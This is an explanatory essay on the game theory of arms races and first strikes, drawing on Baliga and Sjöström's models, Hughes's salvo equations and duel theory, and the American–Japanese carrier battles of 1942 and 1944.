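A bare promise of peace is weak evidence, because an aggressor would make it too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain if the messages governments send only divide them into a tougher group and a gentler one.

A less obvious arrangement does work. Each government sends one of two messages, Dove or Hawk, before it decides. The most aggressive governments say Dove, because this gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. Ordinary peaceful governments also say Dove. Fairly tough governments that would still prefer mutual restraint say Hawk.

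If both say Hawk, both hold back, because committed aggressors never say Hawk and so each knows the other is not one. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the ordinary governments hold back and the most aggressive ones arm. A fairly tough government that says Hawk accepts a greater risk of an arms race, but then knows what its rival will do. It values this certainty more than the others do because it badly wants to match its rival's choice.

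The exchange helps because it separates the fairly tough governments from those that say Dove. In the running illustration, suppose that all the peaceful governments with thresholds below 20 per cent had identified themselves by saying Hawk. Committed attackers would make up about 7 per cent of the remaining governments, and the others would all have thresholds of at least 20 per cent, so the reasoning that led everyone to attack would stop at the first step. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero as the gain from being the only one armed, and with it the share of committed aggressors, approaches zero.

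Talk cannot fully protect peaceful governments, because an aggressor that says Dove will sometimes deceive them. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet. Hitler did not intend to respect it. They think the 1963 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting nuclear tests may have been sincere on both sides. These cases illustrate the strategies but do not test the model, because historians can label a government after they know what it did.

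Baliga and Sjöström also warn that their results on talk do not apply to starting a war if striking first brings a large enough advantage, because the payoffs are then likely to be those of a prisoner's dilemma. Talk would not remove the danger from a faulty warning system either, since that danger does not come from doubt about what the rival wants.

### When talk provokes

Outsiders can start a conflict by sending messages. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström model an extremist who knows how aggressive the leader of country A is, something country B does not know. The extremist wants A to attack and B to hold back, but he can only send a public message before the two leaders decide whether to attack.

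Suppose each leader is more inclined to attack the more likely the other is to attack, as in a stag hunt. The extremist has no reason to provoke B if A's leader will attack anyway or will hold back regardless. He provokes B only when A's leader would normally hold back but would attack out of fear of B. B understands this, so it takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to attack and strikes unless it is committed to peace. A's leader expects that response and attacks, which makes B's belief correct.

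The extremist does harm even when he is silent. From his silence, B infers that A's leader is not one of the moderates who could have been frightened into attacking. Those moderates would otherwise have held back, so ruling them out gives B more reason to expect an attack. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in a Sherlock Holmes story. Every type of leader in both countries would be better off without the extremist, including leaders of A who want to attack as much as he does.

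Baliga and Sjöström's main example is India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants attacked the Indian Parliament. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had sent troops to the Afghan border and was trying to suppress militant groups at home. India mobilised for war, and Musharraf moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Baliga and Sjöström hold that Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored the militants. They say such an attack is moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, because nobody needs to provoke a leader who is already determined to fight.

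The two countries cannot easily agree to ignore the provocation, because an appeal for calm is as hard to trust as any other promise of peace. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström cite President Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran.

In a game like chicken, where each side backs down if it expects the other to attack, the extremist cannot start a conflict in this way. If his message made B more aggressive, it would make A more cautious, which is the opposite of what he wants. A pacifist in country A can now have an effect by organising a peace rally, which signals that A will back down. This makes B more aggressive and so gives A's leader a reason to hold back. It is unclear whether this makes peace more likely overall.

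### When fear makes a rival back down

As a side's fear of being attacked grows, it becomes more inclined to attack if its preemptive motive, W − S, is larger than its predatory motive, F − P. Economists call the two sides' actions strategic complements in this case. If the predatory motive is larger, growing fear makes the side less inclined to attack, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

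*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives these payoffs from a dispute over territory. Each side can leave the border alone or challenge it by sending in troops. If both challenge, they fight. If only one does, the other can give up the land or fight, and the challenger may have a better chance of winning because it moved first. The paper defines first-mover advantage as this increase in the chance of winning, so it helps determine F and S but is not the difference between them.

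Suppose two equally strong sides each hold half the land. All the land is worth 1 to either side, and half is worth 0.71, because each additional acre is worth less than the one before. The table gives the gain from challenging, before subtracting each side's private cost of doing so.

| Cost of a fight | First mover's chance of winning | Gain if the rival holds back | Gain if the rival challenges | Effect of fear |
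|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.29 | 0.40 | More aggressive |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.29 | 0.20 | More cautious |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.00 | More cautious |

Fear makes a side more aggressive when fighting does fairly little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. A side that waits may lose everything, and losing its own half would hurt it more than gaining the rival's half would please it. When fighting would be very destructive, avoiding a fight matters most, as in the game of chicken. When moving first does not improve the odds, a side has less to fear from waiting, because it can still defend itself or give up only part of its land.

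Making a fight more harmful to both sides does not always make it less likely. When the expected harm is low, raising it makes each side readier to give up land, which tempts the other to challenge and increases the risk of a fight. Once the expected harm is so high that a challenged side would give up everything, raising it further makes both sides more careful. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the first effect may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. They mention Khrushchev, who helped revolutionary Cuba, apparently believing that the United States would back down.

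These results assume that a side that has held back can always avoid a fight by conceding. The householder facing an armed burglar may not get that chance, and a country whose rival's missiles are already in flight may not either. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the danger is a surprise attack that leads automatically to war, fear could lead a side to attack when conflict would be very damaging and moving first brings a large advantage.

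## Why did aircraft carriers gain so much by striking first?

How much a side gains by moving first depends partly on its weapons. The aircraft carriers of 1942 were an extreme case, because a carrier that struck first could knock out an equal opponent and take no damage in return. With the war already under way, admirals had to find a way to hit the enemy's carriers before the enemy hit theirs.

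A carrier is a floating airfield whose aircraft do nearly all its fighting. The crew fuels and arms the bombers, lines them up on deck and launches them to attack together, because defenders have more trouble with a large group than with a few aircraft at a time. The target may be two hundred miles away. The carrier has little left to strike with until the bombers have flown there and back and the crew has rearmed them, which takes hours.

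A carrier is also easy to disable. A bomb that tears open the flight deck can stop aircraft from taking off and landing even if the hull and engines are undamaged. If it hits while aircraft are waiting to launch with full fuel tanks, bombs and torpedoes, the fire may destroy the ship. Aircraft that are away at the time may have nowhere to land.

An attacker can prevent a reply by putting enemy warships out of action, which takes much less than sinking them. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed the best-known theory of this kind of fighting. According to excerpts from one of his books in Isegoria's *To this day, most warships have little staying power* (2026), sinking a ship in the Second World War took, on average, five times as many 1,000-pound bombs as putting it out of action.

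### Gunfire and air strikes

Battleships rarely had the chance to win so suddenly. Galvin (1991) points out in *Punching Combat's Equations* that a battleship had to close with the enemy to use its guns, so it gave up surprise and came under fire at the same time. Damage then built up gradually on both sides.

Two American naval officers, J. V. Chase and Bradley Fiske, worked out the arithmetic of such battles in 1902 and 1905. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, describes their models as precursors of his own. Fiske assumed that each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to a tenth of the firing side's remaining strength. If a force of 1,000 meets a force of 500 and both fire together, the larger force still has 841 when the smaller has nothing left.

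On Fiske's assumption, firing first makes little difference at the start. Suppose two forces of 1,000 take turns firing. The first salvo reduces the second force to 900, and the reply reduces the first force to 910. This lead of 10 grows, and if neither side broke off, the force that fired first would win with about 316 left. But it would need nineteen salvoes, and the losing side could turn away long before then.

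A carrier's air strike does its damage all at once. Hughes found that the results of 1942 roughly fit the rule that one carrier's aircraft put one enemy carrier out of action. By this rule, when one carrier meets another, the one that strikes first wins outright. In the four big carrier battles of that year, 13 of the 23 carriers engaged were put out of action.

### The salvo equations

Hughes's advice to commanders was to "attack effectively first", and his salvo equations show what this requires. If A ships on one side attack B ships on the other, the number of B's ships that they put out of action is

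ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁.

Here α is the number of accurate shots that each attacking ship fires, b₃ is the number of those shots that each defending ship can stop, and b₁ is the number of hits that put one defending ship out of action, which Hughes calls its staying power. The loss is therefore the incoming hits minus the hits that the defenders stop, divided by the hits a ship can take. The equation for the other side's attack has the same form:

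ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁.

A negative result counts as no loss, and a side cannot lose more ships than it has.

For carriers, the simplest unit is a whole air strike. One strike disables one carrier, so α, β, a₁ and b₁ are all 1. Suppose at first that neither side has any defence, so a₃ and b₃ are 0, and that side A has three carriers and side B has two.

In an example from Hughes, A has three carriers and B has two. If B strikes first, it disables two of A's carriers, and A's remaining carrier strikes back and disables one of B's. Each side then has one carrier, and B wins the next exchange if it strikes first again, which leaves A one carrier behind. If A makes the opening strike instead, B loses both its carriers and A loses none, so A ends up three ahead. Hughes counts the difference between the two opening strikes as four carriers.

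Now suppose that each carrier's fighters and guns can stop half a strike, so a₃ and b₃ are 0.5. B again attacks first with two strikes, but A's three carriers stop one and a half of them, so B disables only half a carrier. The model treats a half-disabled carrier as having half its striking power, so A replies with two and a half strikes. B's two carriers stop one of these, and the rest disable one and a half of B's carriers. The table gives what each side has left after one exchange.

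| Who strikes first | No defence | Each carrier stops half a strike |
|---|---|---|
| B, with two carriers | A has 1, B has 1 | A has 2.5, B has 0.5 |
| Both at once | A has 1, B has 0 | A has 2.5, B has 0 |
| A, with three carriers | A has 3, B has 0 | A has 3, B has 0 |

B can make up for being outnumbered by striking first if the carriers have no defence, but not if they have a moderate one, because A's extra carrier then helps protect the other two as well as adding a strike. If each carrier could stop two thirds of a strike, B's attack would do no damage.

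The table also shows how a single large strike helps the smaller side. When both sides strike at once and neither has any defence, A loses two carriers, because B's carriers have all delivered their attacks before any of them is hit. In a gradual gun battle between forces of the same relative strength, B's fire would weaken as its ships were hit, and A would lose only about three quarters of one ship.

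Armstrong (2013) shows in *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire* that firing first is never worse than firing at the same time as the enemy, which is never worse than firing second. The order makes no difference if one side is too weak to get through the other's defences. In one of his examples, four ships fight five identical ones. Each ship fires four missiles, can stop two incoming missiles, and goes out of action after three hits. If the four fire first, they lose 1.33 ships, but if both sides fire together, they lose all four.

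Armstrong also fitted a version of the model that allows for chance to the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, where two American and two Japanese carriers struck each other at nearly the same time. In this version, the Americans lose an average of 1.82 carriers in such an exchange. Striking first would have reduced that loss to 0.17, while bringing a third carrier but still striking at the same time as the Japanese would have reduced it only to 1.57.

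A single American carrier facing two opponents, however, would have gained almost nothing by striking first. It could not have done enough damage to weaken their reply, so its average loss would have been 0.99 instead of 1.00. This is why the word "effectively" matters in Hughes's maxim.

These estimates are averages from a model fitted to one battle, and luck could have changed the result a great deal. *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea* (Armstrong and Powell, 2005) includes a version of the model in which each squadron succeeds or fails as a unit, which gives a 90 per cent range of zero to two carriers lost on each side. Another version treats every aircraft as independent and gives much narrower ranges. Armstrong and Powell think the truth lies somewhere between the two.

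Their results also show how weak carrier defences were in 1942. In both versions, four American carriers would have been enough for a 95 per cent chance of disabling both Japanese ones. For a 95 per cent chance of losing none of their own, the Americans would have needed 11 carriers in one version and 21 in the other. Replacing bombers with fighters would have reduced American losses but also weakened the American attack. With fighters making up 65 per cent of the aircraft instead of about 25 per cent, the average American loss in the aircraft version falls from 1.82 to 1.02, and the average Japanese loss falls from 1.44 to 0.56.

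By 1944 the American defence was much stronger. Isegoria's *The phenomenal shift in tactics during World War II* (2026), which also excerpts Hughes's work, lists more fighters, more anti-aircraft guns and better damage control among the reasons. Radar gave warning of attacks, and codebreaking left the Japanese little chance of surprise. The American fleet no longer needed to attack first. Hughes could match the 1942 results without the defence terms a₃ and b₃, but he needed them to match the 1944 results.

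### Finding the enemy

A fleet cannot strike first at carriers it has not found. Galvin argues that once a fleet could deliver its firepower in one blow, scouting became as important as shooting. Hughes quotes a writer who compared opposing carriers to "blindfolded men armed with daggers in a ring".

In the simplest form of Hughes's model, a side either finds the enemy and attacks or fails to find it and does nothing. He later added a scouting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the attacker's striking power. Poor scouting reduces the damage by more than this factor alone, because the defenders can still stop as many strikes as before. In the example with half-strike defences, A's three carriers disable both of B's if their scouting is perfect. If the factor is 0.5, only one and a half strikes find the target and B stops one, so A disables half a carrier, a quarter of the damage it would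 do with perfect scouting.

Another factor represents how ready the defenders are. If B surprises A so completely that A's fighters and guns stop nothing, B's two strikes disable two carriers instead of half of one. A side that finds the enemy without being seen can therefore meet a weaker defence and then face a smaller counterattack.

Scouting would matter even more if each strike could disable several ships. Before the war, naval aviators expected one carrier's aircraft to destroy more than one enemy carrier. Had they been right, a single carrier could have beaten two by finding them first. Hughes calls such a situation unstable because the stronger side can no longer count on winning. He thinks it could arise between warships armed with missiles. He proposes building ships that can take more hits or having more ships, both of which help a fleet even when the enemy finds it first.

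The equations are useful for seeing which changes would make a first strike more or less valuable, but they cannot forecast a battle. Galvin notes that they treat all the ships in a force as alike and ignore the range of their weapons. Hughes reports a study of 14 battles from the two world wars in which simple models reproduced the results well, but only with facts known afterwards, such as which ships fired and how often they hit.

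### When to launch

A commander who has found the enemy may still have a reason to wait, because the first sighting report may give the wrong position or the target may be at the edge of the bombers' range. Waiting can make the strike more likely to succeed, but it also gives the enemy time to launch. Mathematicians study this choice in games called duels.

In the simplest duel, two players with one bullet each walk towards each other. Both become more likely to hit as the distance shrinks, until at point-blank range neither can miss. Let h be one player's chance of hitting from the current distance, and let k be the rival's.

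In a noisy duel, each player hears the other fire. If the rival fires and misses, the player can walk up and shoot without risk. A player who fires now therefore wins with probability h, the chance of hitting. A player who lets the rival fire now wins with probability 1 − k, where k is the rival's chance of hitting. Firing first is better when h + k is greater than one, and the best moment to fire is when the two chances add up to one. This follows from the payoffs in Yanovskaya's *Duel*.

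Suppose the player's chance of hitting is 30 per cent and the rival's is 50 per cent. Firing wins 30 per cent of the time and letting the rival fire wins 50 per cent of the time, so the player should wait. When the chances reach 40 and 60 per cent, both choices win 40 per cent of the time. At 50 and 70 per cent, firing wins 50 per cent of the time and letting the rival fire wins only 30 per cent, so the player has waited too long.

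The condition is the same for both players, so a good shot and a poor shot should fire at the same moment. If either becomes more accurate, their chances of hitting add up to one sooner, and both should fire from farther away. An admiral facing an enemy with better aircraft would have a reason to launch earlier, even if his own had not improved.

In a silent duel, neither player can tell whether the other has fired. A player who misses is in less danger than if the shot had been heard, because the rival does not know that it is safe to come closer. But always firing at the same moment becomes a mistake. Suppose both players' chances of hitting rise together, and one player always fires when they reach 50 per cent. The rival can fire just before then and hit about half the time. The rival is hit only if it misses and the other player then hits, which happens about a quarter of the time.

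Each player should therefore choose the moment at random. If each player's chance of a hit rises steadily from zero to one, the best strategy is to wait until it reaches one third, then fire at a chance of t with probability density 1/(4t³). This favours earlier shots, with half coming before the chance reaches about 45 per cent. The average chance at the moment of firing is 50 per cent, the same as at the fixed moment in the noisy duel. Games with several bullets are harder to solve, and Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, traces their general solution to the mathematician Rodrigo Restrepo.

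A carrier battle partly resembled both duels. An admiral could not hear the enemy launch, and might learn of a strike only when it appeared on radar, too late to launch his own bombers. Once the attack was over, he knew the enemy would need hours to prepare another. Unlike a duellist, he might have held some aircraft back, and he could sometimes avoid a fight.

Both duels also assume that the players can see each other from the start. *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty*, published in *Operations Research*, drops that assumption. The first player sees the second throughout, but the second detects the first only at some random distance. While it is unseen, the first player can move closer and improve its shot without being fired at. But it doesn't know when it has been detected, so the longer it waits, the greater the risk that the second player is already choosing when to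 fire.

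## Did the side that struck first win the carrier battles?

American and Japanese carriers fought five major battles, four in 1942 and one in 1944. Both navies expected the first strike to decide such battles. During the 1930s the US Navy set its two largest carriers against each other in exercises. Wildenberg (2005) reports in *Midway* that the one that struck first won "time after time".

The real battles were less consistent. In all four carrier battles of 1942 the Americans were the first to hit an enemy carrier, but they won decisively only at Midway. At both the Coral Sea and Santa Cruz they lost a large carrier and the Japanese did not. At the Philippine Sea in 1944 the Japanese launched first but lost three carriers and sank none.

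The table counts small "light" carriers along with the large ones. Some of the damaged ships could soon fly aircraft again.

| Battle | Carriers | Who found whom | First to launch at carriers | First to hit a carrier | American carriers | Japanese carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral Sea, 7–8 May 1942 | US 2, Japan 3 | Main forces found each other within minutes | US | US | Lexington sunk, Yorktown damaged | Shoho sunk, Shokaku damaged |
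| Midway, 4 June 1942 | US 3, Japan 4 | US found Japan nearly three hours earlier | US | US | Yorktown sunk | Akagi, Kaga, Soryu and Hiryu sunk |
| Eastern Solomons, 24 August 1942 | US 2, Japan 3 | US found Ryujo, Japan found the US carriers | US | US | Enterprise damaged | Ryujo sunk |
| Santa Cruz, 26 October 1942 | US 2, Japan 4 | Found each other within minutes | Japan | US | Hornet sunk, Enterprise damaged | Shokaku and Zuiho damaged |
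| Philippine Sea, 19–20 June 1944 | US 15, Japan 9 | Japan found the US first | Japan | US, by submarine | None sunk | Taiho, Shokaku and Hiyo sunk, three damaged |

### Coral Sea

In May 1942 a Japanese fleet set out to capture Port Moresby, on the south coast of New Guinea, and the carriers Lexington and Yorktown went to stop it. Both sides spent the morning of 7 May attacking the wrong ships, according to *H-005-3*, a history by Samuel Cox (2017), then the director of the US Navy's history office.

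A Japanese scout mistook an American oiler for a carrier and the destroyer escorting it for a cruiser. The Japanese usually kept half of each carrier's aircraft in reserve, but this time Rear Admiral Chuichi Hara sent a full strike of 78 aircraft. They sank the destroyer and wrecked the oiler. Meanwhile an American scout meant to report two cruisers but used the code word for carriers. The Americans launched 93 aircraft before they learned of the mistake. These aircraft came across the light carrier Shoho, which had only 18 aircraft, and sank it with far more bombs and torpedoes than they needed. For some hours neither side had a large strike left to send if the enemy's main carriers appeared.

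That evening 27 Japanese aircraft flew over the American carriers without seeing them through the cloud. On the way back, some mistook Yorktown for one of their own ships and tried to land on it. Nine of the 27 did not return.

The next morning, scouts from each side reported the other's main carriers at about 8:20. The Americans began launching at 9:00, and the Japanese strike set off at 9:30. American dive-bombers, which release their bombs in a steep dive, attacked Shokaku at 11:00, about 15 minutes before the Japanese reached Lexington and Yorktown. Attacking first did not prevent the Japanese attack, because the Japanese bombers had already been in the air for an hour and a half. The Americans would have had to hit the Japanese carriers before 9:30.

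Three bombs left Shokaku unable to operate aircraft, while cloud hid Zuikaku. Lexington took two torpedoes and two bombs and seemed to have survived, until petrol vapour from a cracked tank exploded and the crew had to abandon ship. Yorktown took one bomb and was soon flying aircraft again. Zuikaku was undamaged, but the air groups of both Japanese carriers had suffered so badly that Zuikaku had no complete group ready for Midway a month later. The Japanese called off the landing at Port Moresby, so the Americans achieved their aim despite losing the larger carrier.

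In Armstrong's model of the battle, the Americans lose an average of 1.82 carriers as the battle was fought and 0.17 if they strike first. If they strike second, they still lose 1.82 on average, but the Japanese lose only 0.10 instead of 1.44. Moving from second to first therefore shifts the balance of losses by about three carriers in the Americans' favor, in a battle involving four carriers. In the model, striking first means landing the whole attack before the other side launches, which the Americans missed by 90 minutes.

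In the model, a large enough fleet can also strike second and still disable most of the enemy's carriers. Four American carriers would have disabled an average of 1.88 of the two Japanese carriers after being struck first. Two American carriers could not have done this, because the Japanese attack would have left them almost nothing to strike back with.

### Midway

In June four Japanese carriers approached the American island of Midway, and three American carriers, forewarned by codebreaking, were waiting to the north-east. Cox (2017) explains in *H-006-1* that Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, knew the target, the approximate date and roughly how many enemy carriers to expect. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, combined decoded messages with other evidence to predict where the carriers would first appear, and was nearly right. The Japanese did not expect American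 carriers to be nearby. In an earlier Japanese war game, the officer playing the Americans had done much what Nimitz later did, and the umpire had ruled it impossible.

The Americans still had to find the Japanese carriers on the day. Wirtz (2026) writes in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?* that a flying boat from Midway sighted them at about 5:30 in the morning, while the Japanese had no report of American carriers until about 8:20. By then Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo had sent 108 aircraft to bomb the island. He had also started rearming his reserve aircraft for a second attack on Midway, although his orders were to keep them ready to attack ships.

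Wildenberg thinks doctrine, meaning the principles each navy trained its crews to follow, mattered more than luck. The Japanese assigned no scouting squadrons to their carriers and relied mostly on a few floatplanes from other ships. Each American carrier had a squadron of dive-bombers that could also scout. American carriers also had room for more aircraft because crews parked them on the flight deck as well as in the hangar. Wildenberg argues that one of these additional squadrons made it possible to hit three Japanese carriers at once. The Japanese sailed all four carriers together, which helped them organise large strikes but meant that a single sighting could expose the whole force.

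Other evidence shows American weaknesses. Cox (2017), in *H-005-2*, says both navies neglected scouting, although exercises had taught both that the side that found the other first would usually win. The Japanese were much better at coordinating launches from several carriers. They launched 108 aircraft against Midway from four carriers in seven minutes, while the Americans took nearly an hour to launch 90 from two. The American squadrons then flew to the target separately.

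As a result, the first American attacks, by aircraft from Midway and the carriers, went on for more than two and a half hours without scoring a hit on the Japanese fleet. Torpedo bombers had to fly low, slow and straight, and 42 of the 51 that attacked were lost. But the attacks delayed the Japanese reply. The Japanese carriers kept turning to avoid bombs and torpedoes, and kept launching and landing fighters, so their crews could not line up bombers on deck. Cox says the Japanese still needed at least 45 minutes to launch when the decisive attack came, not the five minutes given in older accounts.

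That attack came at about 10:20, when two squadrons of dive-bombers from Enterprise and one from Yorktown reached the Japanese carriers at the same time. Yorktown's squadron had taken off more than an hour after the others, and nobody had planned for them to arrive together. In *H-006-4* (2017), Cox calls their timing "a total fluke". The Enterprise squadrons had found the fleet by following a Japanese destroyer that was hurrying to catch up after hunting a submarine. Hornet's dive-bombers never found the fleet. Within minutes Akagi, Kaga and Soryu were on fire, Akagi from a single bomb.

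Hughes's rule of thumb, that one carrier's aircraft put one enemy carrier out of action, gives the right result for Midway, but partly by accident. Under the rule, three American carriers disable three of the four Japanese carriers, the fourth disables one American carrier in reply, and the two remaining American carriers disable the fourth. In the actual morning attack, one of the three American air groups hit no carriers, and the other two disabled three between them.

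The fourth Japanese carrier, Hiryu, could hit back because none of the dive-bombers at 10:20 had attacked it. The U.S. Navy's *Midway Operational Lesson* (2013) notes that Japanese carriers tended to move apart during a battle. Hiryu sent two small strikes, in which seven dive-bombers hit Yorktown with three bombs and torpedo planes hit it with two torpedoes. Yorktown was sailing apart from Enterprise and Hornet, so it had fewer fighters and anti-aircraft guns to protect it. Late that afternoon dive-bombers flying from Enterprise crippled Hiryu, and a Japanese submarine later sank the damaged Yorktown.

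The separation that weakened Yorktown's defence may also have saved the other two carriers, which Japanese bombers never found. In Armstrong and Powell's model of the Coral Sea, the average American loss fell from 1.82 carriers to 1.00 if the two American carriers sailed far enough apart for the Japanese to find only one. The Americans would almost certainly have lost that carrier but kept the other.

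### Eastern Solomons and Santa Cruz

In August 1942 American marines landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, and the Japanese sent carriers to support an attempt to drive them out. Rear Admiral Frank Jack Fletcher, who had commanded at the Coral Sea, did not want to waste another strike on a small carrier. When a flying boat found the light carrier Ryujo at 9:46 on 24 August, he waited four hours for news of the large carriers, but he ended up sending 38 aircraft against the Ryujo anyway (Cox 2017, *H-010-2*).

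Just before 3:00, two American scouts found Shokaku and Zuikaku, but their radio report did not reach Enterprise. American fighters had shot down a Japanese scout before it could report, but the Japanese guessed from its silence that it had met carrier aircraft. They searched the area and launched 37 aircraft at 2:55. Saratoga's bombers fatally damaged Ryujo at about 3:50, nearly an hour before the Japanese hit Enterprise with three bombs. The Americans had struck first, but the bombers that hit Enterprise had not come from Ryujo.

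A second Japanese strike could have done much worse. It was ten minutes away while Enterprise was steaming in a circle with a jammed rudder, but a Japanese radio operator miscopied the American position, and the strike turned away and never found the carriers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Eastern Solomons, 23–25 August 1942* judges that the Allies gained the advantage, but they owed this at least as much to that mistake and to Japanese aircraft losses as to the attack on Ryujo.

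Information was a problem again at Santa Cruz in October. According to *H-011-3* (Cox, 2017), a flying boat reported the position of the Japanese carriers at 3:10 in the morning. Crews on other American ships received the message and assumed the commander, Rear Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, had it too, but he did not receive it until two hours later. By 7:00 each side's scouts had reported the other's carriers. A Japanese strike of 62 aircraft set off at 7:25, seven minutes before Hornet began launching.

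Two American scout planes then bombed the light carrier Zuiho at 7:40 and put it out of action. This was the first hit of the battle, but Zuiho had already sent fighters with the Japanese strike. Japanese bombers reached Hornet soon after 9:00 and left it burning and without power. At 9:27 Hornet's own dive-bombers wrecked Shokaku's flight deck, but Shokaku had launched a second strike more than an hour earlier. Those aircraft hit Enterprise at 10:17. Each large carrier had sent its bombers before the enemy disabled it.

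Nagumo had learned from Midway not to wait. When the dive-bombers for his second strike were ready half an hour before the torpedo bombers, he sent them ahead alone. They hit Enterprise twice, but the torpedo bombers arrived later and missed. A combined attack might have done more damage, but waiting would have increased the risk of losing aircraft on deck. Hornet later sank, while both damaged Japanese carriers survived.

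The Japanese lost 148 aircrew in achieving this success, while the Americans lost 24. Cox writes that Japan's naval air force never recovered. Counting ships therefore overstates the Japanese gain, because they could not replace such experienced crews before the next battle.

### Why the first strike failed in 1944

By late 1942 defenders were already destroying more of the attacking aircraft, but often too late to save their ships. At the Coral Sea the Japanese lost 13 of 51 bombers in the attack on the American carriers, and seven more aircraft came down on the way back. At the Eastern Solomons they lost 18 of 27 dive-bombers. At Santa Cruz they lost 33 of 41 bombers in the first strike on Hornet.

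Many of these aircraft had already dropped their bombs. At the Eastern Solomons the Americans had 53 fighters in the air, but their radar could not measure the attackers' height and the fighters were too low. All the pilots shared one radio frequency, which made them hard to direct. Only about ten fighters reached the dive-bombers before they dived. The new 20-millimetre guns on American ships were deadly, but only after the attackers had released their bombs.

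In June 1944 the Americans invaded the Mariana Islands, and nine Japanese carriers came out to fight fifteen American ones in the Philippine Sea. The Japanese could launch first because their aircraft had longer range. The U.S. Naval Institute's *One Big Turkey Shoot* notes that the American carrier commander, Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher, did not at first know where the enemy carriers were. This might have been disastrous in 1942.

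On 19 June the Japanese sent several waves of aircraft, and the Americans shot down hundreds of planes. A web history, *World War II Pacific naval campaigns*, credits the attackers with one direct hit, on the battleship South Dakota. American submarines sank the large carriers Taiho and Shokaku the same day. On 20 June American aircraft reached the retreating Japanese fleet and sank the carrier Hiyo. The National Park Service's *Battle of the Philippine Sea* puts the total Japanese loss at 480 aircraft. Another web account, *U.S. “Turkey Shoot” in Philippine Sea*, says three more Japanese carriers were damaged.

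The American defence had changed. According to Edwards's history of the fast carrier force, directing fighters by radar from a ship began with experiments in 1941, which drew on British experience. Directing fighters this way against a large attack required better equipment and training. The Americans also had enough carriers to group three or four together, so they could share fighters and escorts. In 1942 they had often kept carriers apart because there were too few escorts to protect a larger group.

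Armstrong and Powell's model of the Coral Sea shows why these changes mattered most together. Their figures imply that 51 Japanese bombers reached the American fleet and that American fighters could stop 12 of them. The table shows how many bombers the fighters could have stopped with each improvement, and the average American loss when both sides strike at once.

| American force | Bombers its fighters can stop | Carriers lost |
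|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | 12 | 1.82 |
| A third carrier | 18 | 1.57 |
| Fighters intercept twice as often | 24 | 1.29 |
| Fighters are 65% of aircraft | 29 | 1.02 |
| All three changes | 88 | 0.00 |

No single change stops the whole attack, but their effects multiply. With all three, the fighters could stop more bombers than the Japanese had. The version that treats each squadron as a unit gives an average loss of 0.11 carriers. Either way, the Americans would have gained almost nothing defensively by striking first. They would have disabled about one Japanese carrier on average, even with fewer bombers on each ship.

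The doubled interception rate is an assumption, not a measurement of the 1944 defence, and the Philippine Sea did not test the defence alone. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-032-1* lists other Japanese weaknesses. Fuel shortages and heavy losses had left most of their pilots poorly trained, and their aircraft were no match for the newest American fighters. The Americans had also obtained a copy of the Japanese battle plan and correctly predicted that nine carriers would come. The long range of the Japanese aircraft helped them strike first, but achieving that range had reduced their ability to survive damage, which made the strike easier to stop.

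### How much an early strike was worth

These battles cannot yield a precise estimate of the first-strike advantage. Armstrong and Powell planned to combine data from all four battles of 1942 but gave up the idea because the battles took different forms, tactics were changing, and some records were better than others.

Midway was the only carrier battle in which the Americans disabled most of the enemy's large carriers before those carriers could launch at them, and the one they missed launched the strikes that led to the loss of Yorktown. In the other battles of 1942, the Americans' first hits came too late to stop the main Japanese attack or fell on a less important ship. A strike that caught carriers before they launched could be worth more than an additional carrier, as it is in Armstrong's model, but a lead of a few minutes was worth little. By 1944 the American fleet could let the Japanese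 attack first and still have all its carriers ready to strike back.

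## Does an advantage in striking first lead states to war?

The carrier admirals of 1942 did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Their countries were already at war, so an admiral who held back would still have to fight, either in a later battle or in the same one after the enemy had found him. Since peace was not a possible outcome of his decision, there was no payoff P and therefore no predatory motive, F − P. A carrier battle is also close to zero-sum, which a prisoner's dilemma cannot be.

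*Striking First*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, calls attacks like those in the carrier battles "operational preemption", in which a commander in an existing war hits the enemy before the enemy can attack. Starting a war is a decision for national leaders, and its political effects reach well beyond the battle. The carrier battles therefore provide some evidence about F − S, the difference between striking first and being struck, but not about whether a government would prefer F to peace.

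### From tactics to policy

The writer Tanner Greer thinks the admirals' logic applies to governments anyway. In *Fear the First Strike* (The Scholar's Stage), he contrasts naval war with the Cold War in Europe, where the likely battlefields were heavily fortified. Planners usually assumed that an attacker there needed three times the defender's numbers, a force nobody could assemble on a whim. A fleet cannot dig in or hold a line. Greer suspects that strong defences on land did much to keep the Cold War stable, and that politicians have not noticed how little of this applies at sea.

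His historical example is Pearl Harbor. He argues that Japanese commanders attacked the American fleet there in December 1941 because they could be sure where to find it in peacetime, whereas they would have had to search for it once war had begun. He thinks this advantage helped push Japan into a terrible strategic mistake.

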